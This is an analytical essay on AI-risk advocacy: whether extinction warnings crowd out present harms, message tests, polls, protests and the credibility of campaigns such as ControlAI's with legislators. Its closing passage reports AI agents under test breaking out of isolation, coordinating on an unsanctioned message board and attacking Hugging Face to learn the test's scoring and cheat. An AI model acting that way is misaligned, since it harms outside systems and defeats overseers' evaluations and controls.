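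On policy, the study cited Biden's order, which covered bias, fraud, privacy and job displacement even though it followed months of publicity about extinction. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and electoral interference. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 better fits the claim that attention to extinction takes attention from present harms, since three of its four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to extinction. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

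The search data covered Google interest in extinction risk and in 14 other topics, people and organisations from January 2022 onwards. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical swing) in searches about extinction went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Searches for lethal autonomous weapons dropped by half a standard deviation after the spring of 2023, but the model did not attribute this to extinction coverage. All the estimates assume that no hidden factor drove both kinds of search, an assumption the author admitted was not accurate.

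Well-known critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers faster during and after the burst of extinction coverage. Funders also continued to support them. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms, without saying over what period.

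The environmental parallel is the least helpful of the five. Concern about climate change did not stop rich countries from cleaning up their air, but most had begun before that concern became widespread. Air pollution still contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, so someone could argue that climate change has drawn attention away from it.

The study ended before the safety community's largest campaigns, but more recent press coverage and legislation also suggest that concern about extinction has taken little attention from everyday harms. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that reporters concentrate more than researchers do on tangible harms to society, such as misinformation and malicious use. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), the OECD has recorded increasing coverage of synthetic media, child safety, fraud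 and job disruption, although the amount varies considerably by theme and over time. The wave of state chatbot bills in 2026 came while the call to prohibit superintelligence was still collecting signatures.

The funding figures show a large imbalance. Coefficient Giving expects to commit several times as much to AI safety in 2026 as the ten philanthropies promised for current harms over an unstated period. But this money displaces work on current harms only if it would otherwise have gone to areas such as bias or surveillance, which seems doubtful for much of it. Until 2024 most of the funder's money went to causes other than AI safety, and those causes are more likely to lose funding. Richards and colleagues allow for this when they warn of a distraction from pandemics and climate change as well.

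None of these indicators shows how an institution chose its agenda. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, gives an example of what they could miss. During the British summit, Vice President Kamala Harris promised to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Many people applauded, but Chen, the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, thought the speech still anchored policy to the idea of "safe AI". Judged by its topics alone, the speech would count as a success for present harms. To test Chen's reading, a researcher would need to know which proposals officials dropped, what they replaced them with, and why.

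Müller and Spielkamp report that a fellowship funded by Coefficient Giving placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the safety community had access to an important office, but not that the office neglected a bill on present harms as a result.

Some present harms are also neglected for simpler reasons than fear of extinction. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that companies and academics overlook AI's effects on users' skills and its potential for addiction. It suggests five reasons for their priorities, including existing legal requirements, companies' financial interests and how easy a harm is to identify. Such reasons are enough to explain why a company fixes hate speech before it studies whether its users are losing their ability to write.

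### Which premises hold

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrote the displacement claim as a formal argument. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so one of the reviewers belongs to the community under attack.) The first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation.
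- It lets companies frame public debate around future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.

The second premise is that talk of existential risk distracts from real harms today if it has these effects. The conclusion follows if both premises are true, so Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

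They found the first effect real but doubted that talk of extinction caused it. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, and ChatGPT is the obvious explanation. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but they were already powerful before people asked them about extinction. They saw little sign of the third effect, that companies consistently steer debate towards the future. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called the results unacceptable and took the feature offline. These examples cannot settle whether companies use extinction talk as advertising, which depends partly on their credibility with officials.

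On the fourth effect, Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic risk. This is good evidence that politicians did not abandon present harms, but weaker evidence that catastrophic risk took no attention from them, because legislators had already spent months on SB 1047 before the veto.

The second premise does not hold in general, because attention is not always zero-sum and concern about a large risk can lead people to look at smaller ones. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a regulator worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data, while one worried about loss of control might think this useless.

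Swoboda and colleagues' verdict that the argument is "largely unsupported" seems right for the argument as they wrote it. But a critic needs to show only one of the four effects, in one institution with a fixed budget, and there is little evidence for or against that narrower claim. Part of their reply also relies on the 2023 study of five indicators, so the two should not count as independent findings.

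Even if attention to extinction does take attention from present harms, that is a loss only if the attention was better spent there. Richards and colleagues compare AI takeover to an asteroid strike, which is so improbable that governments reasonably spend little on it. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher put the chance of an outcome such as extinction from human-level AI at 5 per cent. Even if that estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk would still be far above Price's limit.

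Price's rule establishes that extinction deserves serious attention, but not how much attention it deserves or what should get less. Price wants one community to work on both kinds of risk. Much of the dispute over distraction is about that 5 per cent, and people who disagree about the figure will not agree on what counts as a distraction.

### The reverse fear

Some safety advocates have the opposite worry, that small present-day problems will push extinction out of the debate. If attention is scarce, as Richards and colleagues say, either concern could presumably crowd out the other. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, cite warnings made during the COVID-19 pandemic that governments were focusing so narrowly on it that they neglected less immediate dangers such as climate change and nuclear proliferation.

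In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks, but he did not say that the state had room for only one kind of AI law. His stated reasons for the veto were that SB 1047 could burden the state's AI companies and that it ignored smaller models, which might prove just as disruptive. Two years later Adam's Law, on children's chatbots, passed both chambers almost unanimously. Such votes show that child protection is popular, but they would be evidence that one kind of AI law crowds out another only if legislators had shelved a frontier bill to make time for child protection.

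Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included a group that read only about immediate harms, so they could also have shown whether reading about those harms reduces concern about extinction. Their article reports only how existential headlines affected concern about immediate harms. So there is decent evidence that fear of extinction does not reduce ordinary people's concern about present harms, but almost none about the reverse.

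Advocates of a halt to frontier development sometimes argue that it would also slow job losses and allow time to deal with other harms, whereas a law against deepfakes does nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. The point about deepfake laws is hard to dispute, but a halt would do only part of what its advocates say, because it would apply to new models and leave today's chatbots and surveillance systems running.

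Work on one issue is most certain to take effort from another when the same organisation does both. A group that puts three of its six staff on chatbot bills has three left for everything else, at least until the chatbot work brings in new donors.

### Present harms as causes of catastrophe

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that reducing present harms can also reduce the risk of extinction, which would make the choice easier. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of an existential risk factor, meaning something that may not be an existential risk itself but makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. A war between great powers is the usual example. It might not end humanity, but it could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons.

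They trace several routes from existing or near-term AI to such a catastrophe, none of which requires superintelligence:

- Rivalry between states over AI encourages developers to cut corners on safety, and takes money and attention from other dangers. It also makes war more likely.
- Recommendation systems spread falsehoods and deepen political divisions, so governments find it harder to pass laws and the public is less willing to cooperate in a pandemic.
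- AI surveillance could help a repressive regime to become permanent, which counts as an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if everyone survives.
- Malicious users could get help from AI in designing dangerous pathogens.

Müller and Spielkamp propose a similar chain, in which human rights violations erode democracy and governments then cannot coordinate against existential threats. They complain that longtermists give this chain far less attention than AI misalignment because it is harder to model.

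If these accounts are right, some work on present harms belongs in the extinction agenda because it reduces the risk of extinction. But nobody knows how large the effects are. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen drew their routes as a graph and compared the factors by counting how many sources of existential risk each was linked to, but called any conclusions from this "speculative at best". A long chain of causes can also add very little risk even if each step is plausible, since every step has to happen.

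Their account also does not treat all present harms alike. Relations between states affect five of the six sources of risk in the graph, while relations between states and their citizens affect only one, the permanent repressive regime. A chatbot that encourages a teenager to self-harm has no obvious place in the graph. An advocate who accepted the account would therefore have a reason to work on military rivalry and disinformation, but would need a different reason, such as protecting children, to campaign about children's chatbots. The account makes the choice between present and future risks less stark because some projects address both, but the same advocate would still have to decide whether the next dollar does more against disinformation or in research on keeping advanced AI under control.

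## Which themes move the public to act

Many people worry about AI without treating it as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from late May and early June. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not name it. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, calls this difference between concern and participation a "mobilization gap" in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding proposal on Manifund.

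Campaigners who choose the outside game have to close that gap. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, advise them to start with harms close to people's lives. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. A campaign connects AI to something people already care about, such as their children or their jobs.
2. The salience of AI rises.
3. Lawmakers hear from several groups of voters at once and see a demand for action.
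4. They pass rules, some of which also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

For the third step, they cite research on other causes. Campaigns on civil rights, the climate and guns pushed those issues up the political agenda, while officials and interest groups largely decide policy on issues the public ignores. They call the fourth step plausible but "not automatic", since legislators might stop at a narrow fix such as an age limit for chatbots. Their own experiment concerns only the first step.

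### The Seismic Foundation's message test

The Seismic Foundation, which studies how to get the public to press for AI rules, surveyed 1,063 Americans online on October 20 and 21, 2025. It wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages.

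This method is called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. On an ordinary rating scale people tend to give everything a high mark, but here they have to choose. The simplest way to score a message is to take the number of times people picked it as best, subtract the number of times they picked it as worst, and divide by the number of times they saw it. Suppose that 100 people each see the same four messages once. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

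| Message about | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Extinction | 10 | 45 | −0.35 |

The scores add up to zero because every question produces one best and one worst, so unless all the messages tie, at least one must score below zero, however persuasive they are. The table would look the same whether all 100 people or none of them were ready to sign a petition after reading any of the four messages. In the real test, people saw each message about 3,500 times in total. That is enough to rank the messages with some confidence, but adding respondents would not show how many people a message would move.

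Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Weapons of mass destruction drew modest interest. Respondents more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

The paper's abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the theme came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second to last in some other groups. The theme of weapons of mass destruction appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The safety community counts AI-assisted weapons of that kind among its catastrophic risks, so the test does not show that people are unmoved by catastrophe in general.

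### From a ranking to a petition

Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public". Their test supports only the weaker claim that Americans in October 2025 found three messages about existential risk less compelling than messages about jobs and children. Participants said what would move them, but they did not have to take any action, such as signing a petition.

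The researchers' own focus groups give a reason to doubt the top result. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a reason to act politically. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way could pick the jobs message as best in every question without ever calling a member of Congress.

Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaigner could say on a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme, which was about zero without it. An unusually weak message about extinction could have lowered that theme's average in the same way. Seismic favours campaigning on everyday harms, and its team wrote the messages. That is a good reason to want a test by someone else, though it isn't evidence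 of bias.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who wants safety advocates to change their message, describes a trial that Social Change Lab ran in Britain in March 2026. The trial randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms, then measured their willingness to act on an index. Environmental harms scored highest at 100, followed by job loss at 58, harm to relationships at 38 and human extinction, which scored lowest, at 14. These scores are not percentages of people who would act. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that total combines all the themes, so it does not show which ones produced the signatures.

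Two organisations in two countries, using different methods, therefore ranked extinction last. That part of Seismic's result looks solid for the period before the summer of 2026. The top of the ranking is less certain, because jobs did only moderately well in Britain and Seismic had not tested environmental harms. An American poll from early 2026 suggests this was a serious omission. In RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 29 per cent named higher electricity costs as their biggest concern about AI and 24 per cent named blackouts, against 21 per cent for job loss.

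The structure of a message may matter as well as its theme. In *UK Compass*, a study based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, the strongest of five policy messages named someone responsible, a consequence and a remedy. A message about either superintelligence or jobs could include all three or none of them.

### Why extinction might fail to move people

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak response to extinction, but admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of them applies to AI.

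The first explanation, and the weakest of the three, is that people avoid thinking about death. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded of their mortality become defensive, cling to their existing beliefs and may dismiss the message. The evidence cited comes from areas such as cancer care and advertising, but reluctance to discuss one's own death with relatives differs from reluctance to hear about a danger to everyone. *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, found that people consider preventing extinction a priority for society and want far more resources for it. Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential threats also raised concern, whereas a defensive audience would be expected to dismiss them. Neither project measured political action, so people might still avoid the subject when a campaigner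 asks them for an evening a week.

Exponential growth bias has better support. People underestimate quantities that keep doubling, even when they are highly educated and know about the bias, so a forecast that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster may seem absurd to them. The bias would also leave people surprised later, and in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a slight majority of Americans said AI was developing faster than they had expected. But because the bias can explain only why people disbelieve the warning, it doesn't account for the quarter of voters who thought extinction likely and still ranked other issues higher.

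The third explanation is that runaway AI has no connection to anything people have lived through. Psychologists have found that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues think *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, succeeded partly because so many people remembered a real war. Google searches for "AI regulation" also fit this explanation. They stayed near zero through the extinction statement and the British summit of 2023, then rose in August 2025 when newspapers covered Adam Raine's suicide.

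This third explanation fits the evidence best, though some results from the message test don't fit it easily. Respondents aged 65 and over, most of whom have presumably retired, were among those most moved by messages about jobs. People without children ranked the children theme second. These respondents may care about other people, or find a concrete case easier to picture.

### The case for leading with extinction

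Yudkowsky and Soares have nevertheless taken the warning of extinction to the general public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* recounts that some leading figures in AI safety had spent decades treating mass persuasion as a distraction. Soares has since toured with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and spoken at a street protest, and in February 2026 the two men met Senator Bernie Sanders at their institute's offices. The book became a bestseller, according to Cymposium's *The wrong apocalypse* (2026). ControlAI spreads much the same warning in its sponsored videos and also briefs parliamentarians.

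One argument for their approach is that the message should match the demand. Advocates who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence need voters who want that too, and voters worried about their jobs may ask for something else. The Argument's poll found that voters would support a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. Either might be good policy, but it wouldn't keep a superintelligence under control. Even Leicht, who opposes building a popular movement at all, told Transformer that a movement that tried to address everyone's concerns would end up dropping extinction.

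ControlAI's case rests on its belief that most of the public has never properly heard the warning, and polls give some support to this. In YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, only 9 to 16 per cent of people in each country put AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction, while 53 to 65 per cent chose nuclear war. Best-worst scaling records how people react to a sentence or two, so it cannot show what they would think after a half-hour video explaining the argument.

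*Beliefs about the end of humanity* suggests that such a video might work by persuading people that extinction is likely, since they already accept that it matters. The median American in those studies put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 5 per cent, and people said it would have to be around 30 per cent before prevention became the highest priority.

There is little evidence that persuading people of the extinction risk from AI leads them to act. After Soares spoke at the Harvard Book Store in March 2026, 96 per cent of attendees who took a survey agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and their median estimate of the probability was 70 per cent. But people who chose to hear Soares speak may already have held these views. The Argument's poll is harder for ControlAI to explain, because it found that millions of people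 already thought AI extinction likely but had other priorities. They may have meant "likely" loosely, or believed that nothing could be done. A campaign that also offered a remedy might move the second group to act.

A better reply is that a movement does not need the average voter, because a few thousand unusual people can do a great deal of organising. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of mortal danger moved the safety community itself, which they attribute to its members being unusual. John Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he read Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME, which predicted that everyone on Earth would die. He now runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction. But he thinks advocates must "take side roads to get to the destination" and appeal to people who are worried about their children or about data centres.

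In its larger survey, of about 10,000 people in five countries in June 2025, Seismic also tried to identify the people most likely to act. One group, which it called World Guardians and estimated at 31 million people, votes often and signs petitions. They worry less about their own jobs than about society, and 57 per cent worry about AI making decisions in war. An average for the whole public could easily hide what would move this group to act.

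### Polls after the summer of 2026

Both message tests took place before the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into outside companies' computer systems during security tests. People could then read about examples of loss of control in the news, so there was less reason to think it too abstract. The Argument's pollsters had predicted in June that opinion could move quickly once a theoretical danger became real.

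By the autumn, large majorities were worried about AI. In September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38 per cent who were very concerned. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a similar majority from another survey. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most people also worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though most wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

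Americans are now about as concerned about control of AI as they are about jobs. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. Gallup (2026) found that 79 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States, up from 73 per cent in 2025.

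It is hard to say how much of this concern is new, because pollsters asked different questions. The 73 per cent who were "concerned" in September cannot be compared with the 27 per cent who thought extinction "likely" in June. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found that wording changed the size of the majority against AI but never reversed it. The earlier trend is also unclear. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote in 2025 that concern about losing control of AI was steady at around 60 per cent, while *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a Seismic figure that fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years.

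Fear of losing control was also common before the incidents. In a poll of more than a dozen countries that GZERO Media (2026) reported in June, many respondents called scenarios in which AI "takes control" a major source of anxiety. Seismic's claim that the public finds such scenarios too remote was therefore already doubtful then, and it looks more doubtful now.

Seismic's ranking could still hold, because none of the autumn polls made people choose among its six themes. Respondents could call both jobs and human control very important without saying which would get them to a meeting. The closest to a forced choice was a Quinnipiac University Poll question about whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm or about autonomous AI agents doing it. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose autonomous agents. That result favours campaigns about misuse, including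 military misuse, over campaigns about rogue systems, though a third of the country is still a large audience for a subject that supposedly reaches nobody.

The Associated Press-NORC poll found that Democrats and Republicans agreed on protecting workers and keeping AI under control, but the parties differ on how serious the risks are. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and only 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks "very serious". An organiser who recruits the most worried people first will therefore recruit mainly Democrats.

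Anger may predict public action better than worry does. In an essay for Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab listed anger first among five ingredients of a successful movement, and said that people must also feel they share an injustice. The share of Americans who described themselves as angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). The figures do not show what about AI made them angry.

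### Protests, petitions and planning meetings

Protests about extinction have been small. PauseAI's largest, in London in February 2026, drew around 300 people. The following month, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's San Francisco office for Stop the AI Race, where Soares spoke. Even after the summer, "a small group" of supporters of AI restrictions held up signs before a New York City Council hearing on AI safety, according to a photo caption in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026).

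Data centres bring out far more people. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* contrasts the London march with a petition in one small Pennsylvania town, where more than 1,800 people signed against a proposed data centre and the project did not go ahead. By 2026, more than 800 local groups in 49 states were fighting such projects, and some town meetings moved outdoors to fit everyone. Opponents won nearly all of November's local ballot measures.

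The comparison somewhat overstates the appeal of data centres as a theme. Their opponents have a specific site, a council that will vote on a known date, and neighbours who will pay the same electricity bills. A march against superintelligence has none of these advantages, so the difference in turnout reflects the opportunity to win as well as the appeal of the theme. Job loss also lacks most of them, which may be why it has yet to draw crowds of comparable size despite doing so well in surveys.

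The extinction agenda appears to do better in online signatures, as the call to prohibit superintelligence has far more than the Pennsylvania petition. But signing a statement on a website takes a minute, and the organisers of the call gave several reasons for it besides extinction. Counting calls to lawmakers by what worried the callers would test the themes better than either petition.

The people at the planning meetings also have specific complaints about higher bills, noise and water use. They can win without changing how anyone develops AI, because turning down a data centre doesn't require the company to test its models.

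## What makes warnings credible to policymakers

A legislator who hears that AI might cause human extinction can't check the claim the way residents who oppose a data centre can read the planning application and check their own electricity bills. The legislator has to decide how far to trust the person giving the warning, which depends on that advocate's expertise, apparent motive, candour, track record and associates. The choice of agenda affects all five, and can help with one while hurting another.

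### Borrowed expertise

ControlAI's campaign in the British parliaments is the best-documented attempt to persuade legislators of the risk of extinction from AI. The group began in late 2024 with no contacts there. García Martínez (2025), one of its policy advisers, describes her first months of briefings in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Her sequel, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, continues the account to February 2026. About four in ten of the briefings were for members of the House of Commons, and the rest were for members of the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures.

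García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of these politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". MPs typically had three to five staff, who spent much of their time on constituents' problems.

She could not rely on her own authority either. If she opened by saying that AI poses an extinction risk, the listener would ask why, and an adviser at a campaign group was badly placed to answer. So she opened with the 2023 extinction statement, handed over the list of signatories, explained who Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were, and pointed out the heads of the leading AI companies. Then she explained that developers train AI systems rather than programming them line by line, so they do not fully understand how the systems work. She also compared AI with bridges, medicines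 and aircraft, which companies must show are safe before the public uses them.

Each politician was then asked to support ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which has three short paragraphs. The first reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. The second praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The third calls for the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems.

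A signer therefore endorses regulation and a claim about security, but the text does not call for a ban. On extinction, the signer only repeats what experts have said. An MP who thought extinction very unlikely could sign in good conscience, so the signatures are weaker evidence of belief in that risk than they first appear.

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the statement. The first ten were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and the total passed 100 by February 2026. It reached 125 by 5 May, with 93 from Westminster and 32 from the devolved legislatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* About three full-time staff did the outreach.

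That is fast by British standards. lgonza compared it with eight other campaigns, including Zero Hour, which took five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians' support for a climate and nature bill. ControlAI's rate was about 94 a year, against 45 for Zero Hour. But lgonza belongs to a volunteer group that ControlAI staff helped to found, a conflict of interest that lgonza declares. The commitments also differed, because Zero Hour asked politicians to back a specific bill. Friends of the Earth collected 412 MPs' signatures for a climate motion from 2005 and got a Climate Change Act three years later, a much better result than signatures alone.

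ControlAI's supporters do not all share its aims. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026) that success would include "serious and significant" investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. That could be hard to reconcile with a campaign to stop companies racing towards superintelligence.

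Advocates who work on present harms rely less on experts' authority. A bereaved parent can describe what happened to a child, and an MP can read the chatbot's messages without any technical training. On extinction, an MP has to take the word of experts, who disagree. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing for MPs (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement over what the risks are and how likely they are. An MP who reads it after meeting ControlAI will learn that the list of names represents only one side.

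### Who gains from the warning

Relying on company heads also invites suspicion. Some parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology executives were exaggerating how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. She considers this a fair concern, but answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same.

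In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a widely read blogger on AI and psychiatry, responds to commentators who thought companies had an ulterior motive for their increasingly dire warnings. One version of the theory is that the warnings are hype, since an AI able to kill everyone must also be good at office work. The most popular version is regulatory capture, in which established companies use regulation to shut out competitors. If governments believe AI is too dangerous for most people to build, they might allow only a few large, well-connected companies to build it.

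Alexander makes three points against these theories. The first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. The second is that company leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei was debating the risk with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The third is that such a plot would be very stupid.

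The first two points are strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger as advertising, though Hinton is slightly less independent than Alexander suggests, since he worked at Google until 2023. Election spending is also evidence against a coordinated industry plot, since OpenAI's president and Anthropic funded opposing sides.

Regulatory capture is harder to rule out because it doesn't require insincerity. A chief executive can honestly fear extinction and still prefer a licensing system that his company can afford but a start-up can't. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan raised this worry in 2023. Legislators would learn more by asking who benefits from a particular rule than by trying to judge whether Amodei is sincere.

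A newer criticism is aimed at effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has supplied many of the safety community's funders and staff. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. This raises the suspicion that advocates will ask for too little because their friends and donors work in the industry. Anthropic's funding of Public First shows why outsiders might think so, since it is a conflict of interest even if Public First would have asked for the same rules without the money.

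In a statement published on November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also objected that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute.

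The statement makes it harder to dismiss the whole safety community as marketing for Anthropic. It is less clear what else the statement shows about motive, because some signers were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and may have disliked Anthropic for supporting regulation. The statement also complicates ControlAI's pitch. García Martínez points out Amodei's name, among others, to parliamentarians, but the organisation that collected Amodei's signature in 2023 now tells the public not to trust his company. Amodei could be right about the danger and wrong about how to respond to it, but explaining that would take up part of a 45-minute briefing.

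Campaigners on children's chatbots are rarely accused of hype, because the companies they oppose gain nothing from the publicity. On either agenda, an organisation with no product to sell may also have an advantage over the industry's lobbyists. In Britain, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the main technology department, industry voices outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. Several parliamentarians told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits, and that hearing from someone about the risks was refreshing.

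### Saying what one most fears

When ControlAI first showed its statement to MPs and staffers, they said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed them. The group kept the word because leading experts had used it to describe the risk, and more than 100 parliamentarians signed. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* describes the group's approach as informing lawmakers "without mincing words".

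García Martínez favours candour mainly for practical reasons. Politicians compare notes, so an advocate who tells Labour one thing and the Conservatives another will soon lose the trust of both. An MP who never hears the real argument cannot repeat it to colleagues or defend it in a debate. If the aim is to prohibit superintelligence, a legislator who thinks the problem is chatbots that mislead people will probably write the wrong law.

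The opposing view is that leading with a shared concern is ordinary politics. A trade union that wants safer factories may talk to the public about product quality, and few people consider this deceitful. A bill that requires outside audits can be good for children and help prevent catastrophe, so a legislator can support it for the first reason without knowing the advocate's second. This is the thinking behind the "side roads" that John Sherman recommends.

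The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. ControlAI's statement moves quickly from extinction to national security, which almost every politician already cares about. In September 2026 the group published a letter asking the prime minister to build a coalition against a "national and international security threat". García Martínez also advises campaigners to decide which parts of a policy are essential and give way on the rest.

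A reasonable test is whether a legislator would feel deceived on learning everything else the advocate believes. A group that opens by talking about chatbots and explains its fear of extinction on its website would probably pass. The advertisements that Americans for Responsible Innovation ran against Lori Trahan are a harder case, because they attacked the preemption in her draft bill but left out its rules for frontier developers. Any congressional office that had read the draft could see the omission, and might remember it when the group next came to talk about safety.

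British politicians have been willing to sign ControlAI's statement containing the word "extinction", but it is unclear whether the word helped, because nobody gave a softer version to a comparable group of politicians. Those who accepted a meeting may also have been unusually open to the subject. ControlAI could easily test whether raising extinction helps by opening a randomly chosen half of its briefings with extinction and the rest with another harm, then asking everyone to sign the same text.

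Candour also means admitting doubt, which García Martínez thinks earns more trust than sounding certain. Britain's AI Security Institute admitted doubt in a letter to the prime minister in the autumn of 2026. Its leaders believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain". According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, the prime minister asked the institute to publish the letter, so its uncertainty evidently did not lead him to ignore it.

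### Whether earlier warnings came true

Advocates for children can point to deaths and lawsuits. People who warn of extinction can never show that their main prediction came true, because nobody would be left to check it. They can only point to smaller events that their theory led them to expect. For years, few such events occurred outside laboratory experiments, and opponents called the danger speculative.

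That changed in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

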